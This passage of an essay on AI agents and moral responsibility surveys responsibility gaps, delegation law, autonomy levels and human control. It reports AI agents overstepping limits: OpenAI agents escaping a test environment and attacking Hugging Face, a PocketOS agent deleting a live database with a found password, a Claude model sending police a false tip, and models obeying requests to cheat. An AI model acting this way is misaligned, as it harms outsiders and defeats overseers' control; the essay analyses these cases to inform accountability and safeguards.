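Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and they have less control over it as it chooses more freely. The commander might be held responsible in the same way as an officer who fires long-range artillery and accepts that some shells will miss, but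 Sparrow thinks this is unfair if the aircraft really picks its own targets. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Applied to AI agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, what might happen.
2. An AI agent that learns can cause harm that its developer, deployer and user could neither control nor foresee.
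3. An AI agent cannot itself deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that AI agents cause.

Few philosophers reject the first premise, but a lot depends on how much a person has to foresee to deserve blame. A man who fires a gun into the air in a crowded square doesn't know whom the bullet will hit, if anyone. He is still to blame if it kills a child, because he should have known it could kill someone. If blame required foreseeing the exact victim, hardly anyone would deserve it for carelessness.

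The second premise holds a little less well today. Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. Developers of today's AI agents do most of the training before release and can test the result, so they have more control than the maker of the robot dog. They still can't test an agent on every email and web page it will read. They can often foresee the kind of harm it might do, but not the particular case.

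### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child runs into the road. People still blame him, because he could have decided not to drink or not to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, which means following the blame back from the harm to an earlier choice that the person controlled. The bar owner did not control what her AI agent did to the distributor's records, but she may have controlled whether it could edit them.

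Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but are too young to deserve blame. Yet people do blame the adults who use them. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Sparrow could reply that Lubanga was to blame for recruiting the children, not for each killing they committed. That distinction is valid, but it excuses very little if the killings were a foreseeable result of arming children.

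Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues for tracing with the example of an engineer who sends out a vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders, and she is plainly to blame. Königs argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps must either say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is very hard to believe, or accept that gaps arise only when everyone took proper care and explain what such cases look like.

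A developer might test its agent for a year, restrict its access and add a confirmation step, and the user might follow the instructions, yet the agent could still find a way round the restrictions and wipe a stranger's files. We can trace the harm to the decision to release the agent, but if that decision was reasonable, nobody is to blame. The responsibility gap is therefore real, but much smaller than Matthias suggested.

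Tracing is also difficult inside a large organisation. At OpenAI, the team that saw the warning signs in May did not make the decisions in July. Perhaps each person's mistake was too small to deserve blame for an attack by 700 agents. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI. Königs sets it aside because it doesn't concern machines' autonomy, but in practice it may excuse more people than the unpredictability of software does.

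### Would a gap matter?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. If the harm traces back to a person, people can blame that person. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand a culprit, just as it would be if lightning killed a hiker.

But unlike lightning, an AI agent has a developer who released it for profit. People who lose their files to an agent can reasonably ask its developer for an explanation and for help, even if the developer was careful enough to escape blame. Tigard may be right that they should not insist on a culprit, but they are entitled to more than the hiker's family, who have no developer to turn to.

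Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they do much harm. He argues that the gaps won't make people less careful, as is commonly feared, because only people who took care escape blame, and careless people can still be blamed as before. This argument assumes that outsiders can tell who was careful. A developer that skipped its tests and kept poor logs can claim to have been careful, and the unpredictability of AI agents makes the claim easier to believe.

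Sparrow worries more about respect. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats its enemies like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Königs replies that governments can show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments and, above all, by trying not to kill civilians, which might even require using autonomous weapons. Königs is right that saving a life matters more than what a weapon symbolizes, but a monument doesn't give relatives the explanation Sparrow thinks they are owed.

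In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Champagne objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This objection is largely about wording, since Königs could speak of an absence of blame instead of a responsibility gap.

### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken.

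| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A carefully built and carefully used AI agent wipes a stranger's files |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain a decision to the person it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient how an AI system reached her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain and justify a decision in public | A welfare office cannot say why a contractor's software stopped someone's benefits |
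| Active responsibility | People who see a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | A manager believes that her product's effects on its users are not her concern |

Only the culpability gap requires that nobody deserves blame. The other three gaps can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, and they may matter more in everyday life. A claimant whose benefits have stopped needs to know which record is wrong so that she can have it corrected, and finding someone to blame isn't enough for that. OpenAI's failure to act on the warning signs looks most like a gap in active responsibility.

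Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the gap as new and impossible to close. They also criticise "deflationists" such as Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless failures in AI systems too, provided that the makers reduce the risk of failure as far as the technology allows. But while engineers know roughly what careful bridge-building involves, people still disagree about how much testing and containment is enough for AI agents, so it is often unclear whether an agent's failure was blameless.

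### When people want someone to suffer for it

Strict liability can make a blameless company pay for the harm its AI agent does, but payment may not satisfy the victims. In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone punished but nobody deserves it. He feared that the public would look for scapegoats or lose trust in a legal system that punished nobody.

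Danaher argues that finding a careless engineer doesn't close this gap, because carelessness alone does not deserve retribution. Königs answers that courts can still punish careless people to deter others, and that this might also satisfy the public. It probably would in many cases, but some accidents happen even though everyone was careful. People understandably want someone punished for those too, but nobody is a proper target, and a government should not punish someone just to calm them down.

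Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she chooses, she fails the other and may feel guilty for years. She could make the choice and live with it, persuade herself that it was easy, or pass it to a colleague, who would then carry the burden instead. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but the doctor is free of the burden only if nobody holds her responsible for the machine's choice.

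Danaher limits this claim to certain choices and admits that some systems would make the burden heavier. A hospital that uses such a system has to decide beforehand what it should count, such as years of life saved or chances of survival, so whoever writes the rules makes part of the tragic choice. The argument also barely applies to most of what AI agents do. Deciding whether to delete a customer's database, for example, is not a tragic choice, and nobody needs to be protected from feeling guilty about getting it wrong.

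### Taking responsibility for what one did not control

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver isn't to blame, but people would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by. Similarly, a careful user whose AI agent wipes a neighbour's files has done nothing wrong, but she should apologise and help restore the files because the agent was acting for her.

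In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high rank could write a "blank check", agreeing in advance to bear responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to the harm. A company could ask an executive to accept responsibility for its AI agents in the same way.

But nobody can become guilty by agreeing to be. If a mother confesses to a murder her son committed, the police may believe her, but she has still not killed anyone. The executive can promise to resign or give up her bonus when an agent does serious damage, but that promise doesn't make her deserve blame for something she had no power to prevent. A company could also abuse the arrangement by paying someone well to take the blame while others make the decisions.

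Maximilian Kiener rejects the blank check in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022). He argues that people cannot make themselves liable to blame and punishment in this way, but they can make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. The executive would owe the victims an account of what went wrong and why the company had released the agent. This would fill the gap in moral accountability and leave the gap in culpability open, which seems right if nobody was careless. It would also give her a strong reason to ask hard questions before release. If she then ignored the answers, she would deserve blame in the ordinary way.

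### Could the AI agent be to blame?

The third premise, that an AI agent cannot deserve blame, is more controversial than it used to be. Christian List argued in 2021 that some AI systems could be responsible in roughly the way that organisations are. People blame companies for what they do, although a company feels nothing. An AI agent that can recognise a rule, explain why it matters and usually follow it seems to have much of what blame requires. One of OpenAI's agents seems to have recognised a rule when it noted that its attack was "arguably unauthorized". Whether an AI agent can deserve blame is separate from whether it has legal personhood, which a legislature can grant or refuse for practical reasons.

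Sparrow, on the other side, argues that whoever deserves blame must be a possible subject of punishment, and that punishment must make its subject suffer. An army could switch off or damage a robot, but this would be punishment only if people who later learned the robot was innocent could feel they had wronged it. A robot like that would be a person in the moral sense. Its death would matter as much as a human soldier's, so sending it to war to spare human soldiers would defeat the purpose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses this objection and defends punishing such machines.

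A different argument against blaming AI draws on Peter Strawson's distinction between resentment and the "objective attitude", in which one person manages or treats another instead of holding a grudge. Adults mostly take this attitude towards a toddler who breaks a vase. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that it is the right attitude towards AI systems too.

Sparrow's requirement is probably too strict, since people can blame someone without wanting them to suffer. But blame normally calls on the wrongdoer to understand what they did and to change. If an AI agent writes an apology, its developer still has to find the fault and retrain the model, and the apology is poor evidence that anything has changed. For now, blaming the agent achieves nothing that repairing it would not. Even if that changes, the agent's guilt would not reduce the guilt of its developer or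 anyone else, just as two burglars are each fully to blame for the same burglary.

### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite of a responsibility gap is blame that falls on someone who had little power over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

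One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots to fly by hand. One of them kept pulling the nose up, and the plane lost lift and fell. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, which were serious. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then gave them control when the instruments were least reliable.

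A later case was closer to how companies now use AI agents. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee who was supposed to watch the road was looking at her phone. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had made her the main safeguard in a job where anyone's attention would wander.

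Approval buttons can turn office workers into crumple zones. A clerk who has to confirm 400 of an AI agent's decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, she will probably catch fewer mistakes as the requests pile up. If she misses one, her employer can blame her because she approved it. That is fair only if she had the time and information to spot the mistake and could refuse without getting into trouble. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, similarly argues that talk of autonomous machines hides the people who work behind them and exposes those people to liability.

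Moral theories can create crumple zones too. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) responds to recent escapes by AI agents with a general rule that whoever accepts a service is responsible for relying on it. Under this rule, the company that builds an agent is responsible for acting on the language model's output, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. This could easily produce the kind of human scapegoat Burgess warns against looking for, since the user often knows least about how the agent works and, as he admits, may have accepted its terms with little thought. The rule is more suitable for a software company than for someone who has just installed a shopping agent.

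### Do people cheat more when a machine does it for them?

Delegation may also change how people behave before any harm occurs. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game that gives people a small reason to lie. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60.

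In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the die rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some gave the program a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows two, report two". Others chose whether it learned from honest, somewhat dishonest or completely dishonest examples. A last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate, and about half did.

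| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a program following exact rules | About 75% |
| By a program trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| By a program with a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

More people cheated the less precisely they had to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions spare people the discomfort of seeing themselves as liars. The figure for the dial calls for some caution because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. Someone who picked at random would have had a 14% chance of being classed as honest, almost exactly the observed rate. The main results still held when the researchers measured how much people cheated instead of sorting them into categories.

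Most people instruct an AI agent in ordinary language, so a third study had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a language model. They did not ask the model to cheat significantly more than they asked the human to. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Another 975 people played the human agents, but about half of those told to do the same refused, even though they lost money by refusing.

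The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax on participants' earnings that went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed fully dishonest requests about 60% of the time, less often than in the first task but still more often than people, who carried out about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, whereas a general reminder about fairness often failed. These models are old and the sums were tiny, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current AI agent would help with a real fraud. But human assistants have long stopped some of their employers' wrongdoing by refusing to take part, and an agent that obeys removes that obstacle.

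The experiments give a good reason to reject the excuse that the program, not the person who turned the dial towards profit, did the lying. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were accurate, so people could tell roughly what they were asking for. The vague instruction made the lie more comfortable, but they still had both the control and the knowledge described in the first premise.

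### How observers divide the blame

In other experiments, people judged somebody else's accident. In a 2020 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a human driver and a car's software shared control. If only one of them had made a mistake, observers mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both had, observers blamed the human more. Elish's account would predict this result, which suggests that a jury might be too hard on a user who approved an AI agent's mistake.

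None of this can prove who deserves blame. If most people blamed the safety driver in Tempe and not Uber, they could still be wrong. Experiments are more useful for establishing the facts that blame depends on, such as whether a clerk can stay alert through 400 approvals or whether users understand what a setting does. If most users misunderstand a setting, the developer who designed it is more to blame than the person who switched it on.

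## Which decisions should people not hand over?

Experiments can show what users understand about their AI agents, but not which decisions users should keep for themselves. The law on human agents offers some answers. In Florida, a woman can appoint someone to sell her house but not to vote on her behalf. Only some of lawmakers' reasons for such limits apply to software.

### What the law already reserves

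Most of these rules concern powers of attorney, documents in which one person, the principal, authorises another to handle her property or other affairs. Under New York's general rule, according to an opinion published by Cetient, nobody can delegate acts that require personal performance, either by their nature or for reasons of public policy. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) specifically bar a legal agent from voting in a public election on the principal's behalf, making or revoking the principal's will, or swearing a statement about what the principal personally knows.

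Britain's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* deals with people who can no longer decide for themselves. Nobody can use it to cast their vote or to consent on their behalf to marriage, sex or the adoption of their child. The official notes, *Excluded decisions*, explain that a court handles such an adoption under adoption law instead.

American law is less strict about other decisions but still requires clear permission. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model statute published by the Alaska Bar Association with the drafters' comments, a legal agent needs an express grant to give away the principal's property, change who receives a benefit on her death, or pass the authority to someone else. General permission to do everything the principal could do is not enough. The drafters required an express grant because these powers could put her property and estate plans at risk. The Michigan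 Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) has the same requirement. Florida is stricter still, and a general permission there to do "all acts that the principal can do" gives the agent no authority at all.

These laws mostly restrict who makes the decision, so someone else can usually do the paperwork. In a 2003 Arkansas case, Joe Garrett was in hospital and his brother Larry held his power of attorney. The court held that Larry could not have made Joe's will for him, but it upheld the will because Larry had only passed Joe's wishes on to the lawyer. By the same reasoning, an AI agent could type up a will and arrange for witnesses, as long as the person making the will chooses who inherits.

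### Which reasons apply to software

Courts often call a decision too personal to delegate. In *Personal Delegations*, Boni-Saenz (2013) finds two ideas behind this phrase, that the person's preferences may be unusual and that nobody else may know them. Either way, a substitute is likely to choose wrongly. An AI agent that has read ten years of a person's messages could weaken this argument, because it might predict that person's choice better than a close relative would.

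But a good prediction is not the same as a choice. Suppose AI agents could predict 99% of votes correctly and cast them. Citizens would no longer have to think about the candidates before an election, and some would have changed their minds if they had thought about them. Thinking about a proposal of marriage can change a person's mind too. Countries differ, however, in how far they let people hand over a vote. British voters who will be away on polling day can appoint a proxy, whom they have to trust to vote as they asked.

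Boni-Saenz objects that banning delegation is itself a decision in favour of leaving things as they are. Donald Luster had Alzheimer's disease, and his daughters, who were his guardians, suspected his wife of abusing him. When she sued for a legal separation, they asked for a divorce on his behalf. A Connecticut trial court refused to let them because it considered divorce too personal, but an appeals court disagreed. If nobody could have asked for a divorce on his behalf, Luster would have had no way to end the marriage.

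That objection is strong for people who can't decide for themselves, but most users of AI agents can. A ban on letting software vote or file for divorce leaves them free to do either themselves. For someone like Luster, an AI agent's record of what he used to want could be useful evidence, but a guardian who can explain the decision to a judge should still make it.

Protection from abuse is the reason that applies most directly to software. An AI agent has no personal interest in its user's money, but the company behind it may, and a stranger can plant instructions that redirect the money. Making gifts, adding beneficiaries and allowing the agent to pass on its authority should therefore each need a separate approval. Under Florida's approach, a user who told an AI agent to do anything she could do would have authorised nothing. She would have to specify what she wants it to do, which would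 be inconvenient but would make her wishes clear.

The rule on sworn statements also suits AI agents, because nobody else can honestly swear to what a person saw. The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police contained such a claim.

### A right to a human answer

Other laws protect the person a decision is about. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

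Suppose a letting company's AI agent rejects a tenant because she missed three rent payments. She was in hospital at the time and has since paid. A person who hears this can decide that the usual rule shouldn't apply, but the software may be unable to take her circumstances into account. This is the best reason for a right to have a person consider the case, and it holds even if the software makes fewer mistakes on average than the company's staff.

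A company can't avoid the limits on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee simply approve each one. European data protection regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores and left the lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily.

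Article 22 offers little protection to people who use AI agents for themselves. When a traveller's agent picks a bad hotel, no organisation has refused the traveller anything, and an agent that overwrites a distributor's stock records has usually not made a decision about a person. But the reasoning behind the article extends to these cases, so anyone who loses money or an opportunity because of an AI agent should be able to reach somebody who can put it right.

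### The case against full autonomy

Four researchers at Hugging Face proposed a much broader limit in February 2025. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they give up control, so developers should not build agents that operate without any human control.

AI agents can be ranked by how much the model controls. In the simplest systems, a program only displays the model's output. In more advanced systems, the model chooses which tool to use, and at a higher level it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code without being confined to limits set in advance.

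Mitchell and colleagues then examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grew, since an accurate agent that needs less guidance saves more time. The risks to privacy, safety and security also grew, and the researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy. Their best argument is that a developer who decides what code an agent can run can also block dangerous actions, such as contact with outside computers, but an agent that writes its own code can create security breaches the developer never thought of. The later attack on Hugging Face supports this argument.

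In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example shows the value of human judgement, but these people had other systems to check the alarm against. An officer who saw only the faulty screen might have made things worse.

Writing code is a poor measure of who is in control, which weakens the proposal. Claude Code would rank at or near the top of the researchers' scale because it writes and runs new code, even when the user can approve or refuse each command. Their definition partly avoids this problem by mentioning limits set in advance, but then those limits matter more than whether the agent writes code.

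Human control also has drawbacks. If a bank's software had to wait for an employee before freezing a stolen card at three in the morning, the thief could keep spending. When information is very complex, users who intervene can also introduce errors the agent would have avoided (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*).

Feng and colleagues think full autonomy may also be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. How safe this is depends on how well the environment contains the agent. OpenAI believed it was testing its agents in a closed environment when they reached Hugging Face.

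The disagreement is smaller than the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper suggests. They favour semi-autonomous agents that people can reliably override, and they don't insist that people approve every step. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. For now, most users have to decide how much autonomy to allow and for which tasks.

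### What the user does at each level

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment, and car makers use a similar scale for self-driving. Feng and colleagues grade AI agents on five levels, based on what is left for the user to do. A hotel booking shows how the levels differ.

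| Level | The user's role | Booking a hotel in New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | She searches, and the agent compares two hotels when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work | The agent makes a shortlist, which she edits, and she can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives preferences and feedback | The agent runs the search and asks whether she would rather save money or be near the park |
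| 4 | Approver, who clears obstacles and confirms important actions | The agent chooses a room and asks her to confirm the $840 charge |
| 5 | Observer, who can watch and switch the agent off | The agent books and pays, and she can read the log |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so the same model could be given different levels of autonomy. A very capable agent can still consult its user, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple enough. Their view contradicts the claim by some developers that better models inevitably lead to more autonomy.

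How dangerous an agent is depends on what it can access as well as its level of autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator is harmless even at level 5, while one with a bank password can do damage at level 2. Feng and colleagues also point out that levels 4 and 5 may differ by only a single click. If a user approves whatever the agent proposes, the risks at both levels are much the same.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. An evaluator would first have the agent attempt tasks alone, then add more human help until the agent succeeded often enough. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the tools or environment changed. Frequent renewal could be a heavy burden for products that change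 every few weeks, although a quicker procedure for small updates would help.

Most products also don't fit a single level. Muse asks for approval before making a purchase, which is level 4 behavior, but completes some low-risk tasks without asking. It makes more sense to choose a level for each kind of decision.

### Four tests for a single decision

Before giving an AI agent standing authority, a user can ask whether she could undo its actions, how much she could lose at worst, whether she could easily check the quality of its work, and whether its actions could harm anyone who never agreed to the risk.

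| Task | Undoing it | Worst likely loss | Checking it | Effect on outsiders | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail into folders | Easy if the agent can't delete | A missed deadline | Easy with a daily list | Slight | Standing authority without deletion |
| Buying groceries each week | Partly possible | $150 with a cap | Easy from the receipt | Slight | Standing authority up to the cap |
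| Answering a landlord about a lease | Hard once the landlord relies on the answer | Her home | Only she knows her plans | The landlord may promise the flat to someone else | The agent drafts and she sends |
| Moving $40,000 of savings to another bank | Often impossible if the account is wrong | $40,000 | Easy before the transfer, too late afterwards | Slight | She approves the amount and the account |

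Sorting mail carries some risk, since the agent could file a court summons under advertising. The user doesn't need to approve every folder but should be able to see what the agent has set aside. Moving savings can be safe if the agent can only move money between two of the user's own accounts at the same bank, because the user can reverse a mistake in a minute. Permission to "deal with my email" or "manage my finances" is too broad because each covers both safe and risky actions.

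Asking has a cost too. Approval is worth requesting, on average, if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the agent has made a mistake, *d* the chance that the user notices it, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of her time. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, which she values at 20 cents. If one grocery order in 50 contains a $30 mistake and she notices half of the mistakes, asking saves her 30 cents per order and is just worth it. If habit has made her notice only one in ten, it saves 6 cents and is not.

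For the savings, a mistake might happen only once in 10,000 transfers. But with $40,000 at stake, asking her first saves 40 cents per transfer on average, even if she notices only one mistake in ten. Losing all her savings at once would also hurt her far more than losing the same amount in small sums over many years. The formula leaves out this difference and so understates the case for asking, which is why the worst loss needs a separate test.

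Decisions that affect other people also need separate treatment. A tenant can decide to risk her own $150, but she can't accept a risk on behalf of her landlord or the next tenant. If her agent posted a review accusing a roofer of fraud, she could delete it in seconds, but he might already have lost a job because of it.

People should write their own wills because choosing heirs is a decision about what matters to them. None of these four tests covers that reason. A will is easy to change while its maker is alive, it costs her nothing, and she can check it in ten minutes. Even an AI agent that passed all four tests should not choose her heirs.

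### When approval is not control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a philosophical account of it with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people who design or use it. If an AI agent is about to move a user's savings and discovers that the new bank has no deposit insurance, it should stop, because she would care about that. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for the results.

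PocketOS seems to have failed both conditions when an AI agent deleted its live database. The agent did not respond to car rental firms' need for the data, and apparently nobody at the company had realised how much the agent could do with the password it found.

A person who only approves decisions may not control them either. The clerk with 72 seconds for each decision can in theory stop the software, but she may approve by habit and become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors she had little chance to catch. Tracing responsibility would lead to whoever designed her job, if that person understood how little she could check.

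People can also control a system without approving each of its actions. A flood barrier that closes automatically when the water rises is under control because it responds to the right reason and its engineers know how it works. If someone had to confirm each closure, people could drown during the delay. By this standard, a spending cap that a user understands gives her more control than many confirmation prompts.

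Tracking is harder to apply when people want different things. A shopping agent that perfectly follows its company's interest in commissions still fails its user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to morally relevant reasons, which would favour the user here, but a landlord and a tenant may disagree about which reasons those are. Their account is therefore more useful for judging whether anyone is in control than for deciding who should be.

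### Widening authority in stages

Nobody can know at first how much authority an AI agent should have. Utah is trying a gradual approach in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October and lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit.

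A doctor approves every prescription the AI system makes for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the doctor reviews the system's decisions afterward. After that, the doctor checks a sample each week. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so its worst mistakes are probably much less serious than they would be with pills. Utah has already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

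If the doctor finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100. After 500 prescriptions without one, the rate is probably below 6 in 1,000. A rate near that limit may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

Weekly samples can miss rare problems for a long time. Suppose the system serves 1,000 patients a week and makes a serious mistake with 5 of them, and the doctor checks 50 cases at random. The doctor has about a 23% chance of seeing any of the mistakes. Patients' complaints and a targeted review of unusual cases would help find them.

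The same method would work for a private user. She could approve her agent's grocery orders for two months, read the receipts for two more, and then check one receipt a month. She should move to the next stage only if the results have been good, not just because the agent has placed enough orders. If the developer replaces the model, some of the old evidence no longer applies, so she should go back to checking more often.

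### Singapore's framework and Microsoft's draft

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) calls it the only formal framework so far that deals specifically with agentic AI. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy AI agents.

Under the framework, organisations should limit the risks before they start using agents, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting each agent's tools and data. People should remain accountable and approve important steps, such as payments or actions that are hard to reverse. Organisations should also test and monitor their agents, and tell users what the agents can do. The framework recommends checking whether human oversight works, because reviewers come to trust automation too much. These recommendations are close to the four tests,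 but companies can ignore them.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, covers the company's own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

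A model that followed Microsoft's last requirement would have stopped at PocketOS when its login didn't work. Singapore's approach would have prevented the accident earlier, by keeping the powerful password out of the agent's reach. As with a read-only mailbox, restricting access is more dependable than relying on the model to stop. Microsoft's rule is useful when somebody has forgotten to restrict something, which will happen often.

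When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, as The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

### AI agents that delegate to other AI agents

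All these limits can fail if an AI agent passes the work to another one. Agency law guards against this by requiring an agent to get the principal's permission before using a subagent, because the principal chose the agent for his judgement and honesty and knows nothing about whoever that agent might pick. The law firm Stimmel Law says the permission must be express. Courts are more relaxed about mechanical tasks, so an estate agent can ask a courier to deliver the contract, though he may not let a friend negotiate the price.

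AI agents need a similar distinction. Little changes for a traveller if her agent starts a copy of itself to compare train times, but if it uses another company's agent and gives it her card details, she is relying on a company she has never heard of. The uniform act's approach fits the second case well, so the agent should need her specific permission, and a general instruction to "sort out the trip" shouldn't count.

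Her instructions can also get lost when one agent passes them to another. If each handover preserves them 98% of the time, five handovers preserve them about 90% of the time. Her request for a refundable room may be lost before the last agent pays.

To limit this, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent should pass on a task only if somebody can verify the result. If nobody can, the agent should divide the task into parts until each part can be verified. It should also pass on only the permissions that each part needs. An agent that books the traveller's airport taxi would get her arrival time, the hotel's address and $60, so a stranger who hijacked it could not spend her $400 hotel budget. But dividing a task does not always make the result verifiable, because a program cannot check for certain whether a hotel is good.

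Teams of AI agents can also become careless, much as teams of people do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why teams sometimes act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or left them to others. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest.

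Human organisations appoint safety officers for the same reason. But a human safety officer can refuse to sign, explain herself to an inspector, or lose her job. A software safety lead may notice more problems but leave people outside the team with no person to turn to. Blycha and colleagues list further questions the law has not settled, such as which decision prevails when two agents of the same organisation conflict, and what happens when agents from different companies fix prices together.

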